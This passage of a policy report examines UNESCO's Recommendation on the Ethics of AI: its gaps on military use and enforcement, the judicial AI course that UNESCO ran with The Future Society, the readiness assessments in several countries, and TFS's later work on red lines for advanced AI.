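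The Recommendation is vague on military use. The September 2020 draft listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises. The final text refers to "dual use" (technology with both civilian and military uses), "security and policing", and a general aim of encouraging peaceful use. In UNESCO's defence, governments limited the text to matters within the agency's mandate, and states discuss autonomous weapons in a group of governmental experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That group has moved slowly. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that states there are still arguing over whether to keep the word "lethal" in their description of such weapons. According to the UN's *Provisional agenda* for the group's 2026 sessions, the group still had to formulate elements of a possible instrument. UNESCO avoided duplicating this work, but governments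 that wanted guidance on military AI in 2021 got very little from either process.

The Recommendation is also weak on enforcement. It creates no complaints body or penalties, and leaves governments to evaluate themselves. UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences told delegates that the agency's role was to support states with practical tools and guidance. The text does call for enforcement at national level, through investigation of harm, remedies for victims and clear rules on liability. Leaving enforcement to states is reasonable where courts and regulators are independent. But where the government controls both, a person harmed by a state AI system would have to seek a remedy from the government that runs it.

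## What The Future Society and UNESCO did after the adoption

On 6 December 2021, thirteen days after the General Conference adopted the Recommendation, UNESCO and The Future Society launched a free online course on AI and the rule of law. It is the best-documented work the two organisations did together. Its subject was close to that of the Recommendation's provision on courts, but the course did not grow out of the Recommendation. The idea came up at The Future Society's Athens Roundtable in November 2020, when governments were still commenting on the draft Recommendation. Prateek Sibal, who led AI projects in UNESCO's digital transformation section, described this origin the week the course launched, in the Internet Governance Forum discussion *AI and the Rule of Law in the Digital Ecosystem* (2021).

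### The course for judges and lawyers

Teaching for the online course on AI began on 14 March 2022 and lasted six weeks, after which people could take the course at their own pace, according to Bar and Bench's *UNESCO announces open registration for new online course on AI*. The National Judicial College, an American school for judges, hosted the course. It had 21 speakers from 14 countries, and students could choose Portuguese or any of the UN's six official languages.

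IAU's *Unesco MOOC Artificial Intelligence and The Rule of Law* credits UNESCO and TFS with developing the course. It lists three supporting bodies: the National Judicial College, the standards arm of IEEE, and Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre on the information society. The Open Society Foundations and a UNESCO fund for freedom of expression and the safety of journalists funded the course. The UNESCO fund's support makes sense because the course was a new subject in UNESCO's Judges Initiative, which had already trained about 23,000 judges and other justice officials, mainly on free expression and the protection of journalists.

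UNESCO's leaflet for the course lists six modules. The first two explain why AI matters for justice systems and how those systems are adopting it. The others cover online courts, algorithmic bias in judicial decisions, human rights, and the ethics and governance of AI. The course left out AI's effect on the substance of the law, which is a large gap for judges. Benes Aldana, the college's president, told the forum that accidents with self-driving cars would force judges to decide whether the owner, manufacturer, software developers or data suppliers were liable. The course probably taught judges more about biased risk scores than about how to settle such a case.

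Isabela Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, gave the forum an example of what the course did cover. Brazil's Supreme Court was testing a system called VICTOR, which checks whether an appeal raises a question of wide social importance. This took a civil servant 44 minutes and VICTOR about five seconds. Ferrari favoured such tools, because some Brazilian lawsuits last 30 years, but she had two objections. First, the parties did not know that the court was using VICTOR, so they could not challenge it. Second, a civil servant had to approve each suggestion, but people tend to trust a machine's answer, so the approval might be a weak safeguard. Under the Recommendation, people should be fully informed when an algorithm affects a decision about them, which addresses the first problem. Its provision for human oversight does not solve the second, because VICTOR already had a human overseer.

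In 2022, more than 4,400 people from over 140 countries registered, according to the Internet Governance Forum. In May 2024, Tawfik Jelassi, UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information, told a meeting that close to 6,000 had taken part, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024). Neither figure is the number of people who finished.

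The course also became outdated quickly because it opened eight months before ChatGPT was released. In late 2023 UNESCO surveyed more than 500 people who work in justice systems in 96 countries, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024). Most had received neither guidelines nor training on chatbots. Among those who used AI tools, 71% relied on free versions and only 16% had access through their employer, so many were probably entering legal work into products that their courts had never checked.

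### The Athens Roundtable and later work on courts

TFS founded the Athens Roundtable in 2019 with ELONtech, a European legal observatory on new technologies, under the auspices of the Greek presidency. STOA (2021), the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, also names IEEE's standards arm as a founder. The Roundtable is a yearly conference where judges, lawmakers, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how the law should govern AI and how courts should use it. The Future Society's *Fourth Edition of The Athens Roundtable Program* (2022) puts attendance since 2019 at more than 3,600. The 2020 edition covered standards and certificates that would help judges know when to trust an AI system, both of which TFS had recommended after its civic debate.

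The Future Society and ELONtech organised the 2021 Athens Roundtable, according to the Council of Europe, which co-hosted it with UNESCO and others. UNESCO also co-hosted in 2020 and in 2023, when the Roundtable met in Washington. Co-hosting was a loose connection by then, as The Future Society's *The Fifth Edition of the Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* lists 11 co-hosts, including two law firms. It also names Yi Zeng, who had coordinated one of the Ad Hoc Expert Group's working groups in 2020, among the expected attendees.

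TFS and UNESCO staff organised a session on African courts at the Internet Governance Forum in 2022. One panellist described a West African country where people filed more than four times as many cases as the courts closed. The panel also heard that electronic registries, online payments, AI document review and similar changes had helped a court of appeal increase the number of cases it resolved by 200% between 2009 and 2019. Most of that increase probably came from ordinary digitisation, because AI could do little with legal documents for much of that decade.

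The organisers meant the session to contribute to a training toolkit that UNESCO was preparing for judges. In a UNESCO survey of 32 African countries, 90% asked for help in preparing their judiciaries for AI. TFS had a smaller part in the next documented session, in May 2024, when UNESCO presented its survey on chatbots in courts. Amanda Leal of TFS, who was on the panel, said that the two organisations had worked together on training for courts, but that TFS now worked mostly on policy for general-purpose AI.

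UNESCO opened its next course on 27 April 2026 with a different partner, the University of Oxford, and with support from the European Union. Neither UNESCO's announcement, reposted in SUFE's *UNESCO and University of Oxford launch a free global course on AI* (2026), nor Oxford Faculty of Law's *Faculty of Law co-creates new online course on AI* names TFS. The new course deals more directly with the decisions judges have to make, such as whether to admit AI-generated evidence and how far to rely on a tool that recommends an outcome. It includes a checklist for examining AI systems. UNESCO planned it in three languages (English, French and Spanish), compared with seven for the course with TFS. According to eucrim's *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*, it draws on UNESCO's toolkit for judges, so it may indirectly include some of UNESCO and TFS's earlier joint work.

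### The Future Society's programmes and the Recommendation

Courts were one of three subjects TFS worked on in the early 2020s. A 2022 OECD biography of Miailhe lists TFS's programmes as the global governance of AI, responsible AI for development, and AI and the rule of law.

The first programme included work for the Global Partnership on AI and advice to the UN. It also brought TFS closer to the Recommendation than UNESCO's consultation summaries suggest. *International AI Governance*, The Future Society's project page, lists a "deliberative" online workshop on AI and education "for UNESCO's Recommendations on the Ethics of AI". UNESCO used the same word for the workshops that partner organisations ran during its summer 2020 consultation, and this was very probably one of them. TFS and UNESCO were also partners in a project for public discussion of AI ethics, which the Paris Peace Forum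 selected for presentation. These entries show that TFS contributed to the consultation, but not that anything said in the workshop reached the Recommendation's text.

The development programme overlapped with the Recommendation's concern for poorer countries, but the Recommendation is mainly for governments, while TFS often worked through companies. Between May and August 2021, for example, it worked on responsible AI with the French bank Société Générale and its 16 African branches. A bank can improve its lending software without any change in national policy.

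The overlap was smaller in culture, gender and the environment, each of which has its own policy area in the Recommendation. Miailhe did co-lead a committee on climate and biodiversity, but at the Global Partnership on AI. TFS spent much of 2020 and 2021 working on uses of AI against COVID-19, including rules for contact-tracing apps. EY's *The Future Society* describes its mission at the time as advancing the "responsible adoption" of AI. That was compatible with the approach of UNESCO, which assumed that countries would use AI and needed guidance on using it well.

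### How UNESCO applies the Recommendation

UNESCO launched the two tools that the Recommendation had promised, the Readiness Assessment Methodology and the Ethical Impact Assessment, in Prague on 13 December 2022, about a year after the adoption. According to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*, its secretariat turned the Recommendation into measurable indicators for the methodology, with guidance from the implementation expert group. Rachel Adams, a South African researcher on AI policy, served on UNESCO's expert committee for implementation, presumably the same group. Miailhe's role as a UNESCO expert may have been in this group too, but his biographies don't make that clear.

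The readiness assessment covers a country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and infrastructure. IndiceLatam reports that Chile was the first country to complete it, and that UNESCO hired a local consulting firm there, which worked with a ministry and finished in under a year. Countries consult experts and other interested groups before UNESCO makes its policy recommendations.

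UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission on science and technology that more than 70 countries, over a third of UNESCO's members, were carrying out the readiness assessment. That number includes countries that have not finished. The assessments also depend heavily on donors. The projects UNESCO describes, funded by Japan, the European Commission and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, cover at most 57 countries. The European Commission's project is piloting both the readiness assessment and the Ethical Impact Assessment in 18 countries, so the Ethical Impact Assessment has probably spread much less widely.

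Chile's assessment found that ministries coordinated poorly on data and that the country had no policy on AI and the environment. Senegal's assessment described farming tools that were trained on data from French-speaking cities and failed in the countryside and in local languages. Kenya's assessment found that 17% of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44% in towns.

It is harder to tell whether such findings change law or policy. El Salvador advanced its national AI agenda after UNESCO presented its assessment there, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, but the assessment also found that the country already had strong laws. *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) reports that Cambodia has worked on data protection, cybersecurity and AI ethics guidelines but has no finished national strategy.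 Cambodia was also discussing AI rules with its South-East Asian neighbours, so not all of that work can be attributed to UNESCO. India released its assessment in February 2026, too recently to judge its results. Better evidence would be a law or budget decision that the government had not already planned and whose drafters cited the assessment.

The United States, which has the most important AI companies, rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but announced in July 2025 that it would leave at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). On 30 September 2026 a Chinese news report, 环球网's *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), still listed UNESCO among the bodies that the United States had said it would quit. The reasons for leaving were unrelated to AI. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) cites American objections to UNESCO's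 admission of Palestine in 2011 and to what the State Department called "divisive social and cultural causes".

The departure does not alter the Recommendation, which never bound the United States. Once the country leaves, it will have no duty to report on how it applies the text. American companies will still face the Recommendation's provisions abroad if other governments write them into their own rules.

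### The Future Society's turn to the most capable models

TFS moved away from this kind of work gradually. It described 2022 as "a year of transition and growth", and in 2023 it commented on the code of conduct the G7 was writing for developers of advanced AI. According to the OECD, Miailhe, who led TFS until December 2023, co-founded PRISM Eval, a Paris company that tests advanced models and studies their inner workings, and AI Safety Connect, which brings together governments, companies and researchers to discuss the safety of such models. By April 2025, TFS was run by Nicolas Moës, an economist who had worked on the European Union's AI Act, according to SCAI's *Nicolas MOES* (2025).

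TFS's current international programme addresses dangers that the Recommendation hardly discusses, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. TFS wants governments to agree on "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that they would forbid everywhere. It also wants shared systems for reporting AI incidents, and stricter rules for powerful models in countries other than the largest powers.

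The Recommendation's sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance was already a kind of red line, but a weak one. TFS's later work helps explain why. After an expert workshop in February 2026, TFS concluded that enforceable red lines need agreed thresholds, a way to verify compliance and a coalition of governments. The Recommendation had the coalition of governments but lacked agreed thresholds and a way to verify compliance.

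The Future Society's agenda has shifted far from courts and UNESCO. None of the 15 publications dated February to November 2026 in its *Research and Insights* is about either. Seven concern Europe, on topics such as the AI Act and the supply of computing power, and most of the others deal with incidents, emergencies, red lines or the verification of international agreements. Thirty countries and the European Union had endorsed a call to control the most advanced models, and in November TFS proposed five steps for carrying it out, beginning with rules that governments could verify.

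TFS continued to consult widely. For the French government's AI summit in 2025, it gathered the views of 10,000 citizens and more than 200 experts, several times as many participants as it had reported for the Global Civic Debate. The Athens Roundtable, which still has the rule of law in its name, reached its seventh edition that year. TFS has also continued to work on Africa. In August 2026, one of its researchers co-wrote a paper on AI-enabled weapons there, which proposes that governments use procurement and regional inspections to test suppliers' claims and reduce the danger to civilians.
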